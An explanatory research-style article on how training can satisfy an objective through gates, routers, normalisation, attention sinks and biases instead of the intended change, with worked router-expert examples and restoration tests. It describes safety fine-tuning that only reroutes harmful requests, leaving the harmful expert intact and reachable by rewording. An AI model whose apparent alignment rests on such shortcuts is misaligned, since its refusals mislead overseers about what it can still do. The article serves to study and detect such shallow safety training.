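# How gates, routers, normalisation, attention sinks and biases can satisfy a training objective in place of the intended change

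## Network components and the ways a training objective can be met

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training adjusts them a little at a time to lower a score called the loss. People who design a training objective usually want a particular change, such as the network gaining a skill, losing a piece of knowledge, or no longer producing a certain kind of answer. But the loss measures only outputs, and more than one change inside a network can produce the same outputs. Training can leave a computation unchanged and instead reduce its result, cancel it, or send inputs elsewhere. Gates, routers, normalisation layers, attention sinks and bias terms all allow this. This matters most for safety training and for unlearning, which is meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while keeping the rest.

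### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a token's vector, and the running total is the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out the update at layer $l$, which in short form is

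$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l} + \text{FFN}^{l}$$

Attn is the output of the attention block, which moves information between tokens, and FFN is the output of the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the residual stream, so a late layer can cancel what an early layer added without any change to the early layer itself.

Attention works through three vectors that each token produces: a query, a key and a value. Stacked into matrices, they give

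$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(QK^{T}/\sqrt{d_k}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax function turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. A token's attention weights therefore always add up to one, even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, describe the usual explanation of what happens then: the spare weight collects on an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives most of the attention although it carries little information.

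A normalisation layer rescales a vector to a standard size before a block reads it. Layer after layer adds to the residual stream, so its length grows, and *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) gives this growth as the reason that normalisation is necessary. The classic version is LayerNorm:

$$\text{LN}(z) = \gamma \odot (z-\mu)/s + \beta$$

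The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ are computed from the coordinates of $z$, $\gamma$ is a learned scale, $\beta$ is a learned constant, and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. RMSNorm, common in newer models, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. BatchNorm, familiar from image networks, computes its statistics across a batch of examples. Dividing every coordinate by a shared number means that a change to one coordinate affects the others. For example, the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has a root mean square of 1. If the last number rises to 100, the root mean square becomes about 50, and dividing by it reduces each of the other three numbers to about 0.02.

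A bias term is a constant that the network adds whatever the input. The feed-forward block shows where it sits:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \phi(xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$$

with weight matrices $W$, biases $b$, and a simple nonlinear function $\phi$. Ferrando and colleagues note that several recent model families leave these biases out. Engineers can put a constant back from outside with a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the residual stream.

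A gate is a learned multiplier that decides how much of a signal passes. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, write it as

$$Y' = Y \odot \text{sigmoid}(XW_\theta)$$

where $Y$ is the signal, $X$ is the input that controls the gate, and the sigmoid function returns a number between 0 and 1. Near 0 the signal disappears; near 1 it passes untouched.

Mixture-of-experts models (MoEs) take selection further. In place of one feed-forward block, an MoE layer has many sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. The router, a small learned map, scores the experts and picks the top $k$. In the notation of Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, the scores and the layer's output are

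$$s = W_r x + b_r, \qquad h = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and the weights $g_i$ are a softmax over the scores of the selected experts. One of the models they studied, Qwen3-30B-A3B, runs 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token.

After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream $h_L$ again and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$ to get a score for each token (a word or word-piece) in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into next-token probabilities, $p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out.

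### What a loss settles and what it leaves open

For a language model the standard loss on one token is $C = -\log p(y)$, where $y$ is the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 about 0.11. The gradient lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. An optimiser step then moves all trainable parameters at once, each against its own slope:

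$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla C$$

with a small step size $\eta$. (Optimisers in practical use add refinements, such as a separate step size for each parameter.) The formula contains nothing about which parameters ought to do the work.

The smallest example of the problem has one weight and one gate. Let the output be $g \cdot w \cdot x$, with $w = 2$, $g = 1$ and $x = 1$, so the output is 2, and suppose the training target is 0.2. Training can reach zero loss by lowering the weight to 0.2 or the gate to 0.1. In the second case the weight is still 2, so anything that returns the gate to 1 restores the old output.

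*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out the general version for two-layer linear networks, $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$. The loss depends only on the product of the two matrices, so replacing them with $W_2Q^{-1}$ and $QW_1$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, leaves the outputs unchanged. The paper even gives a solution whose internal representations form the shape of an elephant when plotted as points, while the network still performs its task perfectly. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. Two such networks can compute exactly the same function with nearly uncorrelated internal representations, and the representations can differ more when the networks have more spare neurons.

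Both groups show that if the network must also have the smallest possible weights, the similarities between its internal representations become unique. But the solution with the smallest weights need not be the one the designer wanted.

Two networks that give the same output on every possible input are equally safe to use, even if they differ internally. Problems arise when they agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere, which the loss also permits. In Braun and colleagues' linear networks, the training loss does not constrain how a network treats input directions that never occur in the data. This is an example of underspecification, which *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines as the situation in which a training procedure could return many predictors with similar expected error. Because the procedure does not distinguish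 between them, it may return a bad one even when a good one is available.

### Architectural shortcuts and the restoration test

Suppose an MoE language model gives harmful instructions when a request is disguised, and one expert contributes most of the harmful text. The developers fine-tune the model on refusals, and it then refuses. The expert may have changed so that it now helps produce the refusal. Or the router may have changed so that disguised requests no longer reach that expert, which would still produce the same harmful text if they did. Either change can result in the same loss on the training prompts.

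From here on, the *intended change* is the change in a model's knowledge or processing that a training objective is designed to produce. An *architectural shortcut* is a change in a gate, router, normalisation scale, attention sink or bias that lowers the training loss but leaves the computation the objective targets largely unchanged. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, call the routing version an "alignment shortcut".

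The mathematics of routing makes this outcome easy to sustain once it has begun. Yoon and colleagues derive the gradient of the loss with respect to the router's score for expert $j$:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \mathbf{1}\{j \in \text{top-}k\}\; g_j\, \nabla_h C \cdot (E_j(x) - h)$$

The first factor is 1 if the expert ran and 0 if it did not. If the expert ran, its score moves according to whether its output would improve on the current mixture. If it did not run, the gradient for its score is zero, and its own weights receive no correction from that token either, because its output never entered the calculation. An expert that is no longer used for harmful requests therefore misses the training that was supposed to fix it.

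A *restoration test* can tell the two outcomes apart. The experimenter puts one component back to its state before training, leaves everything else as training left it, and measures how much of the gain survives:

$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{\text{restored} - \text{before}}{\text{after} - \text{before}}$$

If a model refused 40 per cent of harmful requests before training, 90 per cent after, and 60 per cent with its old router back in place, then 20 of the 50 percentage points gained survive, or 40 per cent of the gain. In practice, the gain often survives only in part. Liang and colleagues, for instance, found that restoring the original routing removed much, but not all, of the safety gain from ordinary fine-tuning.

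Components that train together adapt to each other, so in this test an old router may do badly with new experts simply because the two no longer match. Restoring an equally large random set of components is a sensible control, and Liang and colleagues included one when they restored individual experts. A gain that survives the test could still come from a different shortcut in a component that nobody restored, so it does not prove that the intended change occurred.

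The location of a change also depends on how the network is described. Ferrando and colleagues point out that the learned scale and constant of a normalisation layer can be folded into the weight matrix that follows without affecting the output, so the same change can be described as a change to normalisation or to weights. This is why the definition of an architectural shortcut requires that the targeted computation stay largely unchanged. The name of the parameter that changed is a useful clue, but it isn't enough to identify a shortcut.

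### The difference from shortcuts in the data

"Shortcut learning" usually refers to learning decision rules that do well on data resembling the training set but fail under other conditions, which is different from the subject of this section. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the term in this usual sense in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. For example, a classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them fails on a cow at the beach. In their toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the image, because each shape appeared only in certain corners of the training pictures.

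Gradient descent can lead a model to rely on such a cue even when the model could reach a low loss without it. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, built a task with 300 input coordinates, one of which always gives the right label. Another coordinate is ten times larger and agrees with the label nine times in ten. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but scored under 40 per cent on test data in which the larger coordinate usually disagreed with the label.

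A data shortcut concerns which features of the input an output depends on, and researchers expose it by changing the inputs. An architectural shortcut concerns where in the network the solution is implemented, so the natural test is to change a component. Either can occur without the other. A router might recognise harmful requests of every kind by their content and divert them away from an expert that remains as dangerous as before. Or fine-tuning might thoroughly change a feed-forward block, but only so that it refuses whenever the word "bomb" appears. Both shortcuts can also occur together, as when a router diverts only the requests whose wording resembles the training prompts. That combination is probably the most fragile, because rewording a request is enough to reach the unchanged expert.

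The two subjects share an explanation. Geirhos and colleagues say that architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method together determine which solution a network learns. They add that a convolutional network, which processes all positions in an image alike, could not have used position as a shortcut to tell the stars from the moons.

### When the easy solution is the right one

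A change in a gate, a scale or a sink is not always a fault. If developers want a model to be less confident in all its predictions, a smaller scale in the last normalisation layer does exactly that by shrinking every score before the final softmax. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that sinks are necessary for a task in which the model must average earlier tokens when a trigger appears and output zero otherwise. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats sinks as functional components that rescale other signals.

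This matters for safety when the objective was a proxy for a deeper change. For example, refusals on a set of test prompts are used as evidence that a model will not help with harm in any wording, and wrong answers on a quiz as evidence that it has lost the knowledge. A solution that leaves the old computation intact meets such an objective without making the intended change.

Several kinds of research provide evidence about which solution training finds, but they do not all support the same kinds of conclusions. Theory can cover every model in a class, however it was trained. Ran-Milo's theorems do this for softmax attention, but for a synthetic task. Inspecting trained models shows that a pattern exists and how widespread it is, but not what causes it.

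Retraining a model with an altered architecture comes closest to a controlled experiment. In their work on gated attention, Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants. Because a gate adds parameters, they also trained ungated models with extra attention heads or experts to check that the benefit did not come from size alone. Such runs are expensive, which limits the size of the models researchers can test.

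Restricted training freezes most of a network and updates only one kind of component. Yoon and colleagues trained only the final-layer router of two mixture-of-experts models, less than 0.001 per cent of the parameters, and this was enough to change the models' success rates on competition mathematics. Such a result shows what a component can do by itself, but ordinary training, which updates every parameter, may meet the objective in another way.

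Before-and-after comparison examines that ordinary case directly, by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original. But a large change in the weights may have little effect on behaviour, and a tiny one may account for most of the new behaviour. Only an intervention such as the restoration test can show which changes the new behaviour depends on.

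## Why gradient descent changes one component before another

Gradient descent updates every parameter at each step, but some change much faster than others. Parameters with larger gradients produce most of the early drop in loss, which leaves little error for the slower ones to correct. Differences in speed can therefore determine which solution training reaches, including whether it relies on an architectural shortcut.

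### A router and an expert with one number each

Take an MoE layer with two experts. On a disguised harmful request, one expert adds harmful text with strength $u = 4$ and the other adds none. The router gives the unsafe expert the weight $p = \text{sigmoid}(z)$, where $z$ is the difference between its scores for the two experts. At the start $z = 0$, so $p = 0.5$ and the harmful score is $pu = 2$. Safety training minimises half the square of that score:

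$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}(pu)^2$$

The slope of a sigmoid is $p(1-p)$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z} = pu \cdot u\,p(1-p) = 2 \cdot 4 \cdot 0.25 = 2, \qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial u} = pu \cdot p = 2 \cdot 0.5 = 1$$

The ratio of the two slopes is $u(1-p) = 2$, so the router moves twice as fast as the expert. A step of size 0.5 lowers $z$ to −1 and $u$ to 3.5. The router's weight is now 0.269 and the harmful score is 0.94, less than half its previous value.

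Now apply the restoration test. With the old router weight of 0.5 and the new expert, the score is 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75. Training had lowered the score by 1.06, and only 0.25 of that survives, so about three quarters of the gain was routing. Restoring the old expert and keeping the new router gives 1.08 instead, and 87 per cent of the gain survives. (The two surviving shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the score is a product.)

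Longer training does not repair this. If the steps are very small, the quantity $u^2/2 - z - e^z$ stays constant, so we can follow the expert and the router together. When the score has fallen to 0.1, the expert's output is still 2.74. Restoring the router brings the score back to 1.37, so two thirds of the 95 per cent reduction came from routing. The expert's slope has also dropped from 1 to about 0.004, because the closing router multiplies every correction that reaches the expert. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) shows a similar effect in real models, where the router's selection frequency scales the gradient that each expert receives during unlearning.

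When the router starts out nearly certain, the expert changes faster than the router, because a sigmoid is almost flat near its ends. At $p = 0.9$, for example, the ratio $u(1-p)$ is 0.4. If the expert's harmful output is weak, changing the routing also does little to reduce the loss. *GRIP* (2026) points out that with the router's weights frozen, routing decisions still shift when earlier experts change the vectors that reach the router.

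### What changes under Adam

The calculation so far used plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with other optimisers, most often Adam. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes that on the first step this estimate is just the size of the current gradient, so every parameter moves the same distance and only the sign of its gradient matters.

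In the example, equal steps of 0.5 take $z$ to −0.5 and $u$ to 3.5. The router's weight becomes 0.378 and the score becomes 1.32. Restoring the router brings the score to 1.75, as it did under plain gradient descent, but this undoes about 63 per cent of the gain rather than 76 per cent.

For a small step, a parameter's contribution to lowering the loss is its slope times the distance it moves. Under plain gradient descent, that distance is proportional to the slope, so the contribution is proportional to the slope squared. The router's slope here is twice the expert's, so it contributes four times as much. Adam moves parameters by roughly equal distances, which reduces the router's advantage here to about 2 to 1 but doesn't remove it.

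With realistic numbers of parameters, Adam could make the expert account for most of the gain. Suppose the expert's output is the sum of 100 weights of 0.4, each multiplied by 0.1, so that $u$ is still 4. Plain gradient descent moves $u$ exactly as before. But if each weight moves as far as a single parameter would, the effects add up and $u$ moves ten times as far. With equal steps of 0.05, $z$ falls only to −0.05 while $u$ falls to 3.5, and restoring the router undoes only 15 per cent of the gain. A real router has many weights too, though far fewer than an expert. Raw gradients are therefore weak evidence about which component will produce the gain under Adam, and the restoration test is still needed.

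The optimiser can also change what kind of function a network learns. Vasudeva and colleagues proved this for a two-layer network with fixed output weights, trained on synthetic clusters of points. Gradient descent aligns every neuron with one input direction and separates the classes with a straight line. Descent that uses only the sign of the gradient (Adam without its running averages) learns a second direction and a bent boundary, which is closer to the best possible one. The proof assumes unlimited data and a simplified, linear loss. Even so, it is a reason for caution about the theorems below, because most of them describe *gradient flow*, which is plain gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

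### The race between pathways

Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, study a more general version of the router example. Their network adds up several weight matrices, each behind its own gate: $y = \sum_i c_i W_i x$. After a change of coordinates, the weights $w_i$ and the gate $c_i$ follow

$$\tau_w \frac{dw_i}{dt} = c_i\,(y^* - y), \qquad \tau_c \frac{dc_i}{dt} = w_i \cdot (y^* - y) - \text{penalty}$$

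Here $y^*$ is the target, and the time constants $\tau$ set how slowly each part changes. The weights learn at a speed proportional to their gate. The gate's speed depends on the size of the weights it controls and how well they align with the remaining error.

Sandbrink and colleagues trained such a network on two alternating tasks. At first it met every switch by rewriting its weights while the gates mostly drifted. Later each weight matrix specialised in one task, and from then on the network switched tasks through its gates, much faster than before. This depended on help from the designers, who gave the gates a far shorter time constant than the weights (0.03 against 1.3) and added penalties to keep the gates positive and bounded. Without these, the network went on rewriting its weights, so a learned gate can also go largely unused. (In tasks with enough dimensions, the difference in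 time constants becomes unnecessary.)

These equations suggest that a gate is an easy way to lower the loss mainly when the weights behind it are already large and well organised. A pretrained model about to undergo safety training fits this condition much better than a new model with small random weights.

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, analyse competition between whole pathways. In their gated deep linear networks all units are linear, but gates open or close connections for each example, which lets the network as a whole compute nonlinear functions. The weights $W_e$ on a connection $e$ change according to

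$$\tau \frac{dW_e}{dt} = \sum_{q \,\ni\, e} W_{\text{after}}^T\; \mathcal{E}(q)\; W_{\text{before}}^T$$

The sum runs over every path $q$ that passes through the connection, and $W_{\text{before}}$ and $W_{\text{after}}$ are the products of the weights on the rest of that path. The error term is

$$\mathcal{E}(q) = \Sigma^{yx}(q) - \sum_j W_j\, \Sigma^x(j,q)$$

The first part is the correlation between inputs and targets over the examples for which path $q$ is open. The second part is what all the paths $j$ leading to the same output already explain.

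A connection's gradient is a sum with one term for each path through it, so a connection on many paths learns faster. Paths that are open on the same examples also share an error, so whichever path corrects it first removes the error the others would have learned from.

Saxe and colleagues worked this out for a routing task, in which a network must connect $M$ kinds of input to $M$ kinds of output. If $P$ of the $M^2$ possible routes share a hidden layer, then

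$$\frac{dB_1}{dt} = k\sqrt{P}\;B_1 B_2\,R, \qquad \frac{dB_2}{dt} = kP\;B_1^2\,R, \qquad R = S - D\,B_1^2 B_2$$

where $B_1$ is the strength of the input and output layers, $B_2$ the strength of the hidden layer, $S$ the input–target correlation, $D$ the variance of the input and $k = 1/(\tau M^2)$ a constant. $R$ is the remaining error, and all learning stops when it reaches zero. With ten kinds of input and output, a hidden layer that serves all 100 routes initially learns 100 times as fast as one that serves a single route, if their weights start out equal.

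A small difference in speed is enough to produce a lopsided result. Suppose two pathways with strengths $a$ and $b$ must add up to 1, and the first learns twice as fast:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(1-a-b), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = b(1-a-b)$$

If both pathways start at 0.01, they end at about 0.90 and 0.10. If both start at 0.3, they end at about 0.58 and 0.42, because the slower pathway has less left to learn.

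Saxe and colleagues also found that the race depends on small initial weights. Networks with large initial weights fitted the training routes equally well but did not develop a shared pathway. Networks with small initial weights reliably developed one once training covered about 40 per cent of the routes, and they then handled the untrained routes correctly. The researchers found the same threshold in routing tasks built from rotated and permuted MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

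The theory assumes linear units, squared error and gradient flow, none of which holds in a large transformer. The biggest gap for this question is that the theory's gates are supplied with the data rather than learned, so the equations can predict which open pathway will dominate but not whether a router will change before an expert does. The counting argument plausibly still applies. An output bias or the scale of the last normalisation layer affects every token, so gradients that agree across examples add up there and gradients that disagree cancel out. Sharing is not a fault in itself, since the shared pathway was the solution that generalised in the routing task.

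The optimiser also affects which solution the network learns. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) repeated the routing task with Muon, which DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V4. Muon rescales each matrix update so that all its directions have equal strength. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small batches of examples, the network found the shared solution and extended it to input–output pairs it had not been trained on. With a simplified version of Muon, the network also reached zero training loss, but it did so by memorising each pair separately.

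Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, reply that noise from small batches can restore the old order, in which strong features are learned before weak ones. For a feature with learned strength $\theta$ and target strength $s$, simplified Muon without noise follows $d\theta/dt = \sqrt{\theta}\,\text{sign}(s-\theta)$, so strong and weak features grow at the same speed. Enough noise smooths the sign function, and after rescaling time the equation becomes $d\theta/dt = \sqrt{\theta}\,(s-\theta)$. A feature with target strength 4 then starts growing four times as fast as one with target strength 1. The theorem assumes a linear network, no momentum, and noise that is equally strong in all directions, which batch noise is not. Dragutinović and colleagues' routing runs already used batches, so presumably the noise has to be large relative to the gradient to have this effect.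 Jacobs and Burkholz do find that smaller batches lead to simpler internal representations in vision transformers and language models.

### Constant answers come first

The most widely shared pathway ignores the input. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) study networks that first learn the *optimal constant solution*, the single output that gives the lowest loss when given for every input. For squared error, this is the average of the training targets.

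A constant output can greatly reduce the loss. For example, 90 per cent of the targets in a fine-tuning set might be refusals, coded as 1, and the rest helpful answers, coded as 0. A model that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 0.9, while one that always outputs 0.9 has an error of 0.09. This change removes nine tenths of the loss without teaching the model anything about which requests are harmful.

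Gradient descent can reach this solution quickly through bias terms. In a two-layer linear network, $\hat{y} = W_2(W_1x + b_1) + b_2$, the gradient for the output bias $b_2$ is the average error over all examples. The gradients for $W_1$ and $b_1$ contain a factor of $W_2$, and the gradient for $W_2$ contains the hidden activity. Both factors are small when the initial weights are small. If a typical initial weight is 0.01, the output bias may start with a gradient around a hundred times larger than the others.

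Rubruck and colleagues make this precise with the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how strongly the error on one example changes the output on another. For a network with a single output, early in training, it is

$$\text{NTK} = \sigma^2\left(2X^TX + \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T\right) + \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T$$

where the columns of $X$ are the inputs, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the initial output weights, and $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T$ is a matrix of ones, which moves all the outputs together. The ones inside the bracket come from $b_1$, and a small $\sigma^2$ weakens their effect. The ones at the end come from $b_2$ and have their full effect at once, even if the bias itself starts at zero.

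They also prove that a deep linear network learns the constant part of the solution fastest if every example has the same total similarity to the rest of the dataset, in its inputs and in its targets, and the similarities are positive. This symmetry condition holds exactly in their hierarchical toy task but only roughly in natural data. In experiments, convolutional networks that learned the task from handwritten digits went through the same early stage, and so did people who practised a version of it with pictures of planets and plants over three days.

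Leaving out bias terms, as some recent language models do in their feed-forward blocks, does not prevent the effect. Convolutional networks without biases still learned the constant answer first, because the digit images resemble one another and any feature they share can act as a bias term. When Rubruck and colleagues moved each class to its own part of a larger image, so that the classes did not overlap, the early constant stage disappeared.

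In all these experiments, the networks moved past this stage and learned the full task. The stage lasts only if training stops early or the constant answer satisfies the objective. For example, if a fine-tuning set contains only refusals, always refusing gives zero loss, and no error remains from which the model could learn to tell requests apart.

### Learning one unit at a time

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends the account of simplicity bias, the preference for simple solutions, to fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. Its theory defines a solution as simple if a network with few units could compute it, where a unit is a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head.

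The theory starts from saddle points, where the gradient is zero although the loss could still go down in some direction. Suppose a small network has reached its best solution and we add a unit whose weights are all zero. If a unit with zero weights always outputs zero, the larger network computes the same function and its gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that the solutions of small networks reappear in larger ones as points of zero gradient, usually saddles. They also prove that two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and so stay identical, which makes a wide network behave like a narrower one. Training from small weights can then move from saddle to saddle, adding one or a few effective units each time, with a long plateau in the loss at each saddle.

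Gradient descent changes only a few directions at a time because they grow at different rates. In a two-layer linear network, the part of the weights along the $k$-th direction of the data grows like $e^{s_k t}$, where $s_k$ is the strength of that direction. If the initial weights have size $\epsilon$, then when the strongest direction reaches 1, the second-strongest has only reached about $\epsilon^{1-s_2/s_1}$. For $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and a strongest direction twice as strong as the next, that is about 0.01.

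In simplified attention without a softmax, the heads separate because their early growth resembles $dv/dt = v^2$, in which larger values grow disproportionately fast. A small random difference at initialisation therefore decides which head performs the task. If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.008, the second has only reached 0.038 when the first reaches 1.

The results on saddles hold for deep networks, but Zhang and colleagues prove the dynamics only for certain two-layer networks under gradient flow from small weights. When the initial weights are large and random, the plateaus shrink or vanish, and networks with the common tanh activation do not generally follow the pattern. Fine-tuning starts from large trained weights, so the theorems do not directly apply to it. The theorems also concern the number of units, regardless of the kind of change each one makes. They make it plausible that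 training would add one head to suppress a behaviour before rewriting many heads, but they do not predict that training would favour gates over weights.

A gate can change the order in which a network learns parts of a function, but the effect also depends on the loss. Networks usually fit the smooth parts of a target function long before the fine detail. In *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures*, Dolean (2026) multiplied each feature of a shallow network by a fixed local gate. In ordinary regression, this reduced the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning rates from 190,000 to 4.5. With a loss that measures errors in the function's slope, as is common in physics problems, the same gates left a large spread in learning rates and reversed the order.

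### Large steps favour flat solutions

Gradient flow predicts that one of several parallel pathways takes over. Real training uses steps of finite size, and *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that large enough steps can undo this takeover.

Their argument turns on sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss at a solution. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the overshoot grows and training cannot settle there. For a feature of strength $\sigma$ carried by a single pathway of depth $L$, the sharpness is

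$$S = L\,\sigma^{2-2/L}$$

Spreading the feature evenly over $H$ pathways multiplies the sharpness by $H^{2/L-1}$, which is less than 1 for any depth $L$ above 2. With two pathways of 20 layers and $\sigma = 1$, going from a single pathway to an even split lowers the sharpness from 20 to about 10.7 and raises the limit on stable step sizes from 0.1 to about 0.19.

In Kim and Lee's simulations with these values, one pathway took over first, as gradient flow predicts. With step sizes above 0.1, the loss then began to oscillate, and the oscillations moved strength from the dominant pathway to the other until the solution was flat enough to be stable. The same happened when the pathways had different depths, although gradient flow favours the shallower one. If the steps are too large, the dominant pathway overshoots zero and the rebalancing fails.

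The proofs assume linear pathways, squared error, full-batch gradient descent and weights that start aligned with the target. A small tanh network with two pathways behaved the same way. Kim and Lee name MoE models and multi-head attention as next steps.

Large steps can favour architectural shortcuts. Kim and Lee's pathways run side by side, whereas a router and its expert multiply each other along one path. In the earlier router example, with a target score of 0.2, training could shrink the expert to $u = 0.4$ and leave $p$ at 0.5, or it could keep $u = 4$ and lower $p$ to 0.05. The sharpness at either solution is $p^2 + 0.2^2(1-p)^2$, which is 0.26 for the smaller expert and 0.04 for the nearly closed router. The shortcut is the flatter solution here, so large steps would favour it.

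### Weight decay can replace a shortcut slowly

Weight decay shrinks all weights a little at every step, so training gradually moves towards solutions with smaller weights. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that training has two phases when the decay strength $\lambda$ is very small. It first follows nearly the same course as it would without decay, until it reaches a point where the loss is flat. Then, after a time of order $1/\lambda$, it drifts slowly along such points towards smaller weights. The theorem covers general losses, but it assumes gradient flow and requires that training would converge without decay.

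Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, apply a similar idea to shortcuts in the data. If the shortcut solution has squared weight size $V_{\text{sc}}$ and the intended one a smaller size $V_{\text{st}}$, the number of steps before training leaves the shortcut is

$$T = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{V_{\text{sc}}}{V_{\text{st}}}\right)$$

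for step size $\eta$. The symbol $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The logarithm appears because decay removes a fixed fraction of the weights at each step. Weak decay leaves the shortcut in place for the whole of training, and very strong decay prevents learning altogether.

The bound assumes a smooth loss, small steps, a shortcut that training reaches first, and an intended solution with smaller weights than the shortcut. The paper is inconsistent on the last assumption, because the shortcut has the larger weights in the paper's definition but the smaller weights in one of its arguments for why training reaches the shortcut first.

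The experiments support the theory only in part. Truong and Truong trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 pictures with coloured borders that matched the label 95 per cent of the time, then tested them without borders. The weights grew and shrank roughly as predicted, but the delay did not scale with $1/\lambda$. In the basic network, weak decay gave 58 to 69 per cent accuracy and intermediate decay gave 55 to 58 per cent, although the theory predicts that intermediate decay helps. It did help in a larger network with BatchNorm. On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the kind of bird, no decay strength improved accuracy on the hardest group, which stayed below 10 per cent. Truong and Truong did not test language models.

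In the router example, at least, weight decay favours the intended change. With a target score of 0.2, the nearly closed router has $z \approx -2.9$ and $u = 4$, a squared size of about 25. The smaller expert has $z = 0$ and $u = 0.4$, a squared size of 0.16, so the logarithm of the ratio is about 5. With the learning rate of 0.001 and decay of 0.1 used in the CIFAR-10 runs, the bound suggests a delay on the order of 50,000 steps. A learning rate ten times smaller would make the delay ten times longer. A short round of safety fine-tuning would end well before that. A real expert also handles harmless tokens, and the loss on those would keep rebuilding any weights they share with the harmful output.

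## Attention sinks and massive activations in trained language models

Designers added most of the gates and biases in the previous section, but ordinary pretraining also produces some. In trained language models, attention sinks often work as gates and massive activations often work as biases. They are not architectural shortcuts in themselves, because they arise while a model learns to predict the next token, and that objective has no narrower intended change for them to bypass. But they show how easily training can build a gate or a constant out of other parts, and any later safety training starts from a model that already contains them.

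### How softmax turns a token into a gate

Take an attention head with 100 earlier tokens, none of them relevant, so that each has a score of 0 before the softmax. Each token gets a weight of 0.01, and the head adds the average of their value vectors to the residual stream, whether or not that average is of any use. Now add a sink with a score of 8 and a value vector close to zero. Since $e^0 = 1$ and $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$, the weight left for the other 100 tokens is

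$$\frac{100}{100 + 2{,}981} \approx 0.032$$

The sink takes the remaining 96.8 per cent of the weight and contributes almost nothing, so the head's output is about thirty times smaller by default. If a relevant token with a score of 12 appears, it takes about 98 per cent of the weight ($e^{12} \approx 162{,}755$) and the head passes on its value almost in full.

Fine-tuning could use such a gate as a shortcut, reducing a head's output without changing the value vectors that carry the information. For example, if the sink's score is 4 and the other tokens keep 65 per cent of the attention weight, raising the score to 8 cuts the head's output twentyfold. Putting the old queries and keys back would restore the output.

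*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head of this kind in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker that opens the text. Of the value vectors plotted in the paper, the marker's is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest. This resembles the trigger task in Ran-Milo's proof.

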